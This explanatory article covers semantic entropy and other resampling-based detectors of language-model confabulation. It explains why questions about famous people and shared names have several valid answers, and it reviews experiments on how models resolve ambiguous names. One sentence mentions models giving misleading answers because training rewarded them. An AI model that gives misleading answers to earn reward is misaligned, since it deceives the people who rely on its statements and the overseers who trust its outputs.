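# When varied answers are all correct: famous people, names with several meanings, and the detection of made-up answers by language models

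## How does asking a model the same question repeatedly expose made-up answers?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. The model may therefore answer the same question differently when only the random seed that controls the draw changes. ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models, and they sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false statements that read as fluently as true ones.

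People who ask a model a question seldom have the right answer to compare with its response, so researchers have looked for signs of made-up answers in the model's own output. One widely used sign is disagreement among the model's answers when it is asked the same question several times. A consistency-based detector is any method that turns this disagreement into a risk score. Because these detectors treat disagreement as a sign of error, they can flag correct answers when a question has several, as questions about famous people or shared names often do.

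### What counts as a confabulation

"Hallucination" is now used for almost any kind of error a language model makes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for one kind, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model was asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

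The definition leaves out errors that a model makes every time. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data, give misleading answers because training rewarded them, or reason wrongly in a systematic way. Farquhar and colleagues think these errors have different causes and need separate treatment.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. It calls a confidently stated error a confabulation when no rephrasing of the question and no change of sampling settings brings out the right answer, and a semantic illusion when some variant does. By these definitions, the sotorasib error would probably be a semantic illusion. The 2024 sense is the useful one for detectors that work by resampling, because it picks out the errors they can catch.

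### From ten answers to one number

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads more evenly over more outcomes. Semantic entropy groups the model's answers by meaning before computing entropy, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one outcome. Without this grouping, they would count as three, and a model that is fairly sure of the answer would look unsure because its wording varies.

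In the 2024 experiments, the researchers drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged apart from a cut-off for very unlikely tokens. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely tokens. They treated this as the model's best answer and graded only this one as right or wrong.

The program then groups the answers by entailment. One statement entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The test takes the question into account, so "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when the question is "What is the capital of France?" A second language model judges whether one answer entails another. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, and in some experiments DeBERTa, a much smaller model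 trained specifically to recognise entailment. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group when none matches.

The last step gives each group c a probability P(c). The program adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group, after adjusting for their length, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Semantic entropy is then

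SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

with the sum running over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Some companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. For these models, a discrete version sets P(c) to the share of sampled answers that fall into group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

In the discrete version, if all ten answers mean "Paris", they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0, however much the wording varies. If five answers mean "Paris" and five mean "Lyon", then SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A nine-to-one split gives about 0.33, and ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

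Much depends on how the program groups the answers, and it can separate answers that agree or combine answers that differ. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program made two groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake, in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The post recommends checking real examples before relying on the method, and estimates that it takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer.

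### How well it worked in 2024

The usual measure of such detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not indicate what risk score should trigger a warning or how many correct answers will be flagged.

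Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687. For longer texts such as biographies, they split the text into single claims before testing it.

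These figures are dated, since the models are from 2023, but the size of the gap explains why the method caught on. The researchers tested the method on detecting every wrong answer, including the repeated errors it is not designed to find. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations specifically.

### Relatives, and what is in use in 2026

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) predates the 2024 paper and describes a method closely related to semantic entropy, but it scores each sentence of an answer rather than the question. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then drew 20 further versions of each and checked every sentence of the original against them. In one of their five variants, another model judges whether each version supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the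 score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 versions fail to support gets 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues illustrate the idea by comparing "Lionel Messi is a ..." with "John Smith is a ...". The model is likely to give "footballer" most of the probability for Messi, but for Smith it may spread the probability over many professions, and the one it samples is likely to be false. They attribute this to the model being unsure. The example is awkward, though, because many people are named John Smith and no one profession would be right for all of them.

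By 2026 there are several related detectors of this kind. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software package from the American health company CVS Health that includes seven of them, ready to use with any chat model. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) lists much the same ones. The table gives the main detectors and some that appear mostly in research.

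| Detector | What it computes from the sampled answers |
|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning |
| Number of semantic sets | The count of those groups |
| Exact match rate | Share of further answers identical to the original one |
| Non-contradiction probability | Average probability that the original answer and a further one do not contradict each other |
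| BERTScore, cosine similarity | Average closeness of the answers, with text turned into numerical vectors |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Entropy over a network of graded similarities, without hard groups |
| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | Similarity of each answer to the others, with most weight on the closest |
| EigenScore | Spread of the model's internal states from one answer to the next |

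Methods that use graded similarities address a problem that discrete semantic entropy has with long answers. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) observed that newer models give longer answers, and that longer answers fall into more groups. Once nearly every answer is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy stays near its maximum and no longer separates questions the model can answer reliably from those it can't. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) keeps the mathematics of Kernel Language Entropy but replaces the entailment model with distances between sentence vectors.

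In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors under one protocol on four more recent open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On question answering, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66, and two versions of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.60 to 0.74. Perplexity, which needs only one answer and its token probabilities, reached 0.67 to 0.76 and did better than both methods on all four models, though only barely on Llama-3.2-3B. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, reached 0.74 to 0.81.

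The comparison with 0.790 is not fair, because this benchmark used five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice and reading questions. Still, consistency-based detectors no longer look like the strongest option where other signals are available. Many of them probably remain in use because they need only the text of the answers and no labelled examples.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the Wikipedia-based question set SQuAD. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten sampled answers were identical. They then trained the model further on varied wordings of correct answers, which made its wrong answers vary more and raised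 the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.705 to as much as 0.759.

The share of hallucinations that are repeated depends heavily on what counts as repetition. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) drew only three answers per question and called an error repeated when at least two of them agreed. By this looser standard, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations across four models and three question sets. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model replied "baseball" three times. The reference answer is football, but a consistency check can't catch this error because the replies all agree. For the composer of "The Mission", who is Ennio Morricone, the three replies were "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", so a consistency check catches the error.

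Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, set the strictest test of meaning, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's top answer. On these errors semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Scores can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no spread by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the detector ranks the correct ones as riskier.

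That also means the contrast between varying and repeated errors comes partly from how the errors are sorted. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own version, where the detector's score is almost the same quantity as the one used to sort the errors. When they switched to measures of spread that do not reuse the sorting rule, the gap between the two kinds of error shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29.

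Tan and colleagues found that as Qwen and Llama models grew, errors that varied between answers became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which a model repeats each time it is asked, stayed about as common or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, resampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. A second model may help, because two models seldom repeat the same error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that measuring uncertainty cannot fix errors of this type, and suggests outside fact-checking or cleaner training data.

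### Two kinds of uncertainty

The detector misses errors that the model repeats. It can also raise a false alarm by flagging a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Statistics distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that help explain these false alarms. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the thing in question, such as which face a fair die will show next, and no amount of studying the die removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so someone who cannot name the capital of Burkina Faso can remove it by looking up the answer.

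Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the distinction to language. A model trained mainly on English has high epistemic uncertainty in a language that was rare in its training data, and more text in that language would reduce it. When several responses are equally valid, or a phrase is ambiguous, the uncertainty is aleatoric and remains however much text the model is trained on. Kang and colleagues link hallucination closely to epistemic uncertainty, so a detector should measure that kind.

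Semantic entropy does not separate variation that comes from not knowing the answer from variation among correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that methods able to distinguish the two would make the approach more useful. If a model asked to name a moon of Jupiter answers "Io" five times and "Europa" five times, it gets 0.69 nats, the same score as the model that split its answers evenly between Paris and Lyon.

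## Why can one question about a famous person have several right answers?

Questions about people often have more than one right answer, but their wording makes this less obvious than in a request such as "Name a moon of Jupiter." "What was Benjamin Franklin's occupation?" has several right answers because he worked as a printer, a scientist and a diplomat. It has the same form as "What was Benjamin Franklin's birthplace?", which has only one right answer, Boston. According to *Mention-some readings of questions* (2019), a question in the singular admits only one true answer, so anyone who asks for Franklin's "occupation" seems to expect just one.

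The valid set of a question contains every answer that is correct under some reasonable reading of it. Even specialists disagree about what counts as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists accept "Jimmy Carter" as an answer but not "someone over three inches tall", although it is true. The philosopher David Braun counts the second reply as a correct answer too. Anyone writing a valid set has to decide what the asker could sensibly want, and two careful people may decide differently.

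A question can have several right answers for different reasons, and two checks help tell these reasons apart. The first is whether a clarification from the asker would leave only one right answer. The second is whether the answers are compatible, meaning they can all be true under one reading of the question, or conflicting otherwise.

### One name, several readings

The basketball player Michael Jordan was born in 1963, and the computer scientist Michael Jordan, known for his work on machine learning, was born in 1956. Each man is a reading of the name, meaning one of the people or things it can refer to, so the valid set for "When was Michael Jordan born?" contains both years. Adding "the basketball player" to the question leaves only 1963. The two years conflict because nobody has two birth years, and some researchers define an ambiguous question as one whose answers conflict in this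 way.

Answers about two people who share a name do not always conflict. If the question is "What does Michael Jordan do?", the answers "basketball" and "computer science" could both describe one versatile man. Someone who did not know about the second Jordan could easily mistake this case for Franklin's.

Other names have related meanings. Henry Ford built his first car in 1896, and the Ford Motor Company built its first in 1903, so "When did Ford first build a car?" has two right answers. These answers also conflict, and only one remains right once the question specifies the man or the company.

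The rest of a question often shows which meaning of a name is intended. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *To Know or Not To Know*, which uses 49 names that each belong to a company and to something else, such as a person, an animal or a place. A question about a date of birth must refer to a person, and one about a founding year must refer to a company. But "Ford's date of birth" could still be that of Henry, Gerald or Harrison Ford. In such cases, the researchers chose the person whose Wikipedia page had the most views. Other test collections, such as the AmbER sets, consist entirely of shared names.

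### Polysemy and homonymy

Linguists call a word polysemous when it has several related senses, as "lamb" does for the animal and its meat. They speak of homonymy when unrelated meanings happen to share a form. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) gives the example of a river bank and a financial bank.

Liu describes three ways of deciding whether senses are related, and each has its problems:

- **Speakers' intuitions** differ from one person to the next.
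- **Word history** can link senses that few speakers would connect. Both kinds of bank go back to the same Germanic word, so by this test even the usual example of homonymy comes out as polysemy.
- **Storage in the mind** is a more recent criterion. Homonyms have separate entries in memory, and their meanings inhibit one another, while the senses of a polysemous word share an entry and often prime one another. But distantly related senses behave like homonyms in experiments, so many words that the older tests count as polysemous would change sides.

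The name "Ford", used for both the founder and the company, is a fairly clear case of polysemy. Aleksandrova explains in *Polysemy and Proper Names* that a name can come to denote other things too, through metaphor or metonymy. Metonymy is using a word for something associated with what it usually denotes, as when people call a painting "a Picasso".

The case of the two Michael Jordans is closer to homonymy, since neither man got his name because of the other. But philosophers disagree about whether the two men have different names that are spelled alike or share one name. Sharing one name would explain why "At least one Michael is famous" follows from "Michael is famous" whichever Michael the speaker means. The set of valid answers is the same on either view.

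A sentence that uses two senses of a word at once often sounds odd. Liu's example is "The magazine on the table just held a press conference", and "Ford was born in 1863 and has its headquarters in Dearborn" sounds odd in the same way. This is only a rough test for multiple senses, because "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos" sounds fine even though "interesting" describes the text and "weighs two kilos" describes the paper.

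### One person, several true answers

"Franklin printed a newspaper, studied lightning and negotiated peace with Britain" sounds natural. The name refers to the same man throughout, so Franklin's many occupations are strictly neither polysemy nor homonymy. *Names that Misbehave* contrasts personal names, which have one default referent, with country names such as "France", which have several. The France with a temperate climate is a territory, and the France that helped to found the EU is a political body.

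The question leaves open a detail about Franklin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates this with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and plans to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has a single clear meaning but does not specify which sister. Similarly, "occupation" does not specify which of Franklin's occupations is meant. Each occupation is a facet, one of several true aspects of a single person or thing.

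Trying to clarify a question shows the difference between a reading and a facet. "Which Michael Jordan do you mean?" is a sensible reply, but "Which Franklin do you mean, the printer or the diplomat?" is not, because the asker may not have had either role in mind. Asking next what Franklin did in Paris in 1778 would narrow the original question, not clarify it. The answers "printer" and "diplomat" are also compatible, and a full reply would give both.

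A question can also have several right answers that are compatible with each other when it asks about a person or thing linked to several others. Elizabeth II had four children, Charles, Anne, Andrew and Edward. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. The first season of *American Idol* had three judges, Simon Cowell, Paula Abdul and Randy Jackson.

The number of valid answers depends on whether the asker wants an example or a complete list. Someone who asks where to find coffee normally wants one nearby café, while someone who asks who came to a party may want every name. Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory of questions, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts only the complete answer as right. On that theory, "Who were Elizabeth II's children?" has one right answer, the list of all four, and "Anne" is only part of it. This seems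 too strict for everyday use, at least when the question is "Who is a child of Elizabeth II?"

Questions about relations also show that it is hard to tell an ambiguous question from an unspecific one. In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat "Who played Spiderman?" as ambiguous and think a model should ask which film the user means. But by the test of the three sisters, the question has one clear meaning and several true answers, since Tobey Maguire, Andrew Garfield and Tom Holland have all played the part. Asking about the film is still helpful because users often have one in mind, but it does not always leave one answer, since all three actors appear in *Spider-Man: No Way Home*.

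### Levels of detail

"Ulm" and "Germany" are both correct answers to the question of where Albert Einstein was born, just as "1879" and "14 March 1879" are both correct answers to when. The answers to each question are compatible because they differ only in how specific they are. If the asker says whether they want the town or the country, only one answer to the first question remains.

The answers "Germany" and "Ulm, Germany" differ from Franklin's occupations because the second entails the first. In a theory called inquisitive semantics, a response counts as an answer if it resolves the issue that the question raises, and any more specific response then resolves it too. If "Germany" is enough for the asker, so is "Ulm, Germany". For someone planning to visit the birthplace, "Germany" is not enough because they need to know the town.

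A valid answer needs a minimum level of detail, but there is no maximum. The minimum depends on why someone is asking, which they seldom state. "The nineteenth century" is a true answer to "When was Einstein born?", but few people would find it useful.

### Answers that change, and answers that nobody can settle

Some questions have several right answers because the facts changed during the period they cover. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden held the office until 20 January and Donald Trump held it afterwards, so both names are valid unless the question specifies a date.

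The same question about 1978 presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year, an assumption that is false for 2025. A strict theorist might therefore say that the 2025 question has no correct answer, and that the best reply corrects it by naming both men and the date of the handover. Dhingra's more relaxed treatment is closer to how people talk and makes more sense for a valid set.

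Dhingra also separates factual questions, where variation among a model's answers counts as error, from ambiguous ones, where variation is useful. The president question belongs in both groups because it asks for a fact and has two right answers.

Answers that were true at different times can all be right only when the question leaves the time open. "Who was Elizabeth Taylor's husband?" has seven right answers, because Taylor married seven men, one of them twice. "Who is the president now?" specifies the time, so it has one right answer, and a model that names the previous president is out of date.

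A question can also have several acceptable answers because the facts are disputed. Historians put the birth of Genghis Khan in 1155, 1162 or 1167. At most one of these years is right, but nobody can say with confidence which, and the asker cannot settle it by clarifying the question. A fair list of acceptable answers would include all three years, preferably with a note that they are disputed. The uncertainty is epistemic, but everyone lacks the knowledge, so a larger model trained on the same histories would not remove it.

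Other disputes are more about words than facts. Whether Guglielmo Marconi or Nikola Tesla invented radio depends partly on what counts as inventing it, so the asker can help by saying what they mean by "invented".

The table applies the two checks to each source of variety.

| Source of variety | Example and valid set | Would a clarification leave one answer? | Can the answers all be true together? |
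|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated bearers of a name | When was Michael Jordan born? 1963, 1956 | Yes | No, for a birth year; answers about occupation may look compatible |
| Linked meanings of a name | When did Ford first build a car? 1896, 1903 | Yes | No |
| Facets of one person | What was Franklin's occupation? Printer, scientist, diplomat and others | No | Yes |
| Relations with several values | Who is a child of Elizabeth II? Charles, Anne, Andrew, Edward | Sometimes, if the asker has one case in mind | Yes |
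| Levels of detail | Where was Einstein born? Ulm, Germany | Yes | Yes |
| Change over time | Who was US president in 2025? Biden, Trump | Yes, with a date | Not at the same moment |
| Disputed facts | When was Genghis Khan born? 1155, 1162 or 1167 | No | No |

A question can have several right answers for more than one reason. "Who is a judge on *American Idol*?" has many because the panel has several members and has changed over the years.

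### What fame adds

A question about a famous person tends to have more correct answers, partly because more people write about that person. A village printer of Franklin's time may also have kept bees, taught school and served on the council. If the only surviving record calls him a printer, "printer" is the only answer anyone can check. Biographers have recorded far more about Franklin, including his years as a postmaster.

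Famous people also tend to have several roles, and one often leads to the next. Arnold Schwarzenegger was a bodybuilder, then a film star, then governor of California, and he probably would not have become governor without his film career. Questions about a famous person's awards, honorary posts or well-documented marriages can also have several right answers.

Finally, people name things after the famous. "Washington" is a president, a city and a state, and "tesla" is a unit of magnetism and a make of car. Sedova and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough check. For each name, they counted the entries on its Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists the articles the name could refer to. They also added up nine years of views for the articles on its main meanings. Ten of their names belong to both a person and a company, and nine of these have a disambiguation page.

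| Name | Views of the person's article (millions) | Entries on the disambiguation page |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.4 | 21 |
| Disney | 31.7 | 58 |
| Versace | 22.2 | 13 |
| Ford | 14.0 | 104 |
| Dell | 3.6 | 22 |
| Levi Strauss | 2.3 | 13 |
| Ferrero | 0.4 | 4 |
| Benetton | 0.4 | 5 |
| Philips | 0.3 | 6 |

The three least-read people have names with four to six entries, and the other six have names with 13 or more. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.7. This is weak evidence that fame gives a name more meanings, because the sample has only nine names and the researchers chose them by intuition. The counts also mix things named after the person with unrelated bearers of the name. Ford has so many entries at least partly because it is a common surname and a word for a river crossing.

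Ordinary words have more readings than famous surnames. The abstract words in the collection, such as "Harmony" and "Vision", average about 80 entries, compared with 27 for the names of people. Fame probably adds more facets and relations than readings, though page counts cannot show that.

Fame can also reduce the number of correct answers. Most people who say "Michael Jordan" without explanation mean the basketball player, and in a conversation about sport no other reading is reasonable. The more famous one person is than others with the same name, the weaker the case for accepting answers about the others.

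### What fame does not excuse

Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, so "1901", "December 1901" and the full date are all right answers to "When was Walt Disney born?" They differ only in detail. "5 December 1903" is wrong. Disney was an animator, a producer and a businessman, and a company and several theme parks bear his name, but he has only one date of birth. If a model's answers vary between 1901, 1902 and 1903 as the random seed changes, 1902 and 1903 are confabulations.

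A date that seems false may still be correct under another reading of the question, so those readings should be checked first. If the question had said only "Disney", 1893 would be right for Walt's brother Roy, who founded the company with him. A date can also differ between calendars. Franklin was born on 17 January 1706 by the modern calendar, but the same day was 6 January 1705 by the calendar then used in Boston, where the new year began in March. No such explanation makes 1903 a correct birth year for Walt Disney.

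A question with several right answers can still have wrong ones, some of them plausible. Franklin held many roles, including president of Pennsylvania's executive council, but he was never President of the United States. Historians disagree about when Genghis Khan was born, but nobody seriously argues that it was in 1190.

An answer can also be false even when each part of it is true of someone. "Michael Jordan, born in 1956, won six NBA championships" combines the computer scientist's birth year with the basketball player's championships. It is true of neither man, so it does not belong in the valid set.

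## What does a model do with a name that has several meanings?

When asked about a name with several meanings, a model usually gives only one of the valid answers, depending on how it interprets the name. Experiments since 2021 show that language models and search systems tend to choose the best-known meaning, sometimes even when the question rules it out.

### Knowing both readings and using the right one

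The most detailed experiments date from 2024, so the models they tested are now old. Sedova and colleagues tested six models, from the small Gemma-1.1-7B to GPT-4o, on their 49 names shared with companies. Their four studies test what information a model can give about each meaning separately from whether it picks the right meaning when a task requires it.

In the first study, the researchers told the models which meaning they intended, with prompts such as "Tell me about a company called Amazon", and kept only names that every model could describe in both meanings. They also asked the models directly whether each name could mean anything else. For the ten names of people, Llama-3-70B always answered yes and GPT-4o did so for six, but the other four models did so for one name at most, even though they could describe both meanings of every name.

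In the second study, the researchers looked for each model's preferred reading, the one it adopts when the prompt favours neither. They listed all the names in a category and asked the model to group them by what they had in common. All six models read the names of people and places as companies, but the names of animals and fruits as animals and fruits. The models differed in how they read the names of mythical figures and abstract words.

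In the third study, researchers asked models for a property that should fit only one reading of a name, such as a date of birth or a founding year. Half the prompts also contained a hint, as in "the company Apple". The researchers graded only the reading the model chose, so a wrong date of birth for the right person still passed.

| Prompt | Correct when the question needs the preferred reading | Correct when it needs the other reading |
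|---|---|---|
| No hint | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Hint | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Sedova and colleagues report an overall average of 85.3%, which pools prompts with and without a hint. Without a hint the average is 80.0%. (The four figures in the table average 86.0%, apparently because the published totals for two models contain slips.)

The hint helped, but it did not close the gap between the two readings. For names of people, it lowered the score from 61.7% to 56.7%. When prompted about "a person Versace", some models cited privacy or asked which Versace was meant. Asking seems reasonable, since Gianni and Donatella Versace are both famous.

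In the fourth study, the researchers used yes-or-no questions to check whether the models would confirm their own earlier answers. The models did worst on dates of birth. GPT-3.5 confirmed none of the dates it had given for six people, and Llama-3-70B, the most consistent model overall, fully confirmed six of ten. When asked to explain its answer, GPT-3.5 rejected 5 December 1901 as Disney's date of birth and then gave the same date as the correct one.

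Bad luck in sampling does not explain these denials, because each question ran five times and a single "yes" was enough to count as acceptance. The answer format may explain some of them. The model had to reply with one word and say "no" if it could not answer, so a "no" did not always mean that it judged the date false.

### Popularity explains much of the preference

Sedova and colleagues suspect that a model prefers the meaning that appeared most often in its training data. They could not count how often each meaning appeared, so they used Wikipedia article views as a proxy. The table shows those views alongside the number of models that took the name to mean a person when asked for a date of birth without a hint.

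| Name | Views of the person's article for each view of the company's | Models that took it as a person (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Versace | 3.1 | 6 |
| Tesla | 1.6 | 5 |
| Disney | 1.5 | 6 |
| Ford | 0.95 | 5 |
| Levi Strauss | 0.62 | 6 |
| Dell | 0.49 | 1 |
| Benetton | 0.20 | 3 |
| Ferrero | 0.12 | 4 |
| Boeing | 0.06 | 0 |
| Philips | 0.06 | 1 |

The rank correlation is about 0.8, which is high, but it is based on only ten names. In the clearest case, Boeing, the company's article had about 16 times as many views as the one on its founder, William E. Boeing (the paper's text gives 1.5 times, but its data show 10.8 million views against 0.7 million). Even when the prompt called Boeing a person, Mixtral replied that it was a corporation. When the prompt used his full name, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 both gave his date of birth, so they had the fact but failed to connect it to the surname.

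Popularity only partly explains which meaning a model chooses. When asked for a founding year, all six models took all ten names as companies, including the three better known as people. The article on the jaguar had more views than the one on the car maker, yet no model gave the animal's speed when the prompt said only "Jaguar". Cars also have a speed, so that question was ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that some of the properties they asked about may have this problem.

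Later work supports the idea that training text matters more than fame itself. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often names occur in a model's training data. The model's estimates of popularity followed those counts more closely than Wikipedia views. However, the study did not test how a model chooses between two meanings of a name.

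### Search systems favour the famous too

Many chatbots that look things up rely on a retrieval system, a program that finds documents relevant to a question so that a language model can answer from them. Errors can occur at this step, before the model writes anything. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested how retrieval systems handle shared names.

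AmbER sets, short for "ambiguous entity retrieval", are groups of questions about people or things that share a name. In each set, the "head" is the person or thing whose Wikipedia article had the most views in October 2019, and the others are the "tail". One set pairs Napoleon the emperor with a rugby player, and another pairs Yoko Ono the artist with a judo athlete.

Each question must contain enough detail to identify its subject. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" does this because only one Abe Lincoln, a trombonist, is known for playing an instrument, whereas "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" could be about any man of that name. There are 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other things, such as films and songs.

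The table shows how often four retrieval systems put the right article first for questions about people.

| System | How it searches | Best-known bearer | Lesser-known bearers | Sets with every question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 28.2% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| DPR | Similar vectors | 19.6% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| BLINK | Linking names to articles | 40.5% | 24.6% | 6.6% |
| Bootleg | Linking names to articles | 77.1% | 59.1% | 36.1% |

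For the trombone question, BLINK ranked the article on the president first, the one on his assassin John Wilkes Booth second, and the one on the musician sixth. The gap in accuracy between two entities with the same name tended to be wider when the gap in their popularity was wider.

The questions were specific enough to answer. Seven people, choosing among three articles, picked the right one every time for the sets about people, while the four systems were right between 43% and 80% of the time on the same choice. When Chen and colleagues gave the right article to the model that writes the answer, most of the difference between famous and obscure people with the same name disappeared, so the weak point in 2021 was the search for the article.

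### Newer models still commit to one reading

More recent tests also find that models favor famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions in which a wrong option was better known than the right one. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. In the hardest version of the test, the correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option was −0.89. These questions have only one right answer, so the bias can cause errors as well as narrow the range of valid answers a model gives.

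Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide the most current evidence on questions with several readings. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, they tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two smaller open models on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with a separate version for each reading. A simulated user had one reading in mind and corrected the model if it answered another. They repeated this with each reading as the intended one.

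Without special instructions, the models usually answered without asking what the user meant. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.5% of the conversations without making a wrong assumption or asking a needless question, and GPT-5.4 completed 31.8%.

Those low rates are about what the test's design allows for a model that always gives one valid reading and never asks which is meant. With 1,142 questions and 3,649 readings, such a model would succeed 31.3% of the time, however sensible its choice. The result is therefore good evidence that current models commit to one reading, but weak evidence that they choose badly.

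The researchers found a pattern in the wrong assumptions, which they call the "default entity trap". Models chose the globally dominant meaning, such as the American version of something over the British one, when the user meant the other. "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" is ambiguous in the same way, since "Ronaldo" could be Cristiano Ronaldo of Portugal or the Brazilian Ronaldo Nazário.

When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. The model could evidently notice many ambiguities that it otherwise passed over. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and many of those turns were spent on repeated or irrelevant questions.

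Context helps a model more than skill at comparing names does. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if records from the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five pairs of records, different people had identical names, and every model got all five wrong when given only the names. With evidence from the historical sources, one of the models, Sol, identified four pairs as different people and declined to decide on the fifth. Declining would also have been the best answer when only the names were given, because identical names provide no way to tell two people apart.

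### When repeated answers agree and when they spread

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes between how many correct answers a question has and how many of them a particular model gives. If a model always answers 1963 when asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, the question is still ambiguous, but you can't tell that from the model's answers.

Ten sampled answers are likely to all agree only if the model strongly favors one reading. Suppose a name has two readings, the model knows the right answer for each, and it picks the more common reading with probability p. All ten answers then agree with probability p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰.

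| Probability of the more common reading | Chance that ten answers all agree | Entropy of the two readings (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.06 |

A model's sampled answers almost always cover both meanings of a name if the two are equally likely, but usually only one if it has 99% of the probability. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, use the same formula as semantic entropy to measure how ambiguous a name is in ordinary text. "Oxford" scores high because it refers to the university and to the city about equally often. If a model's answers followed those frequencies, and each meaning had a different answer, the semantic entropy of the answers would match the entropy of the name.

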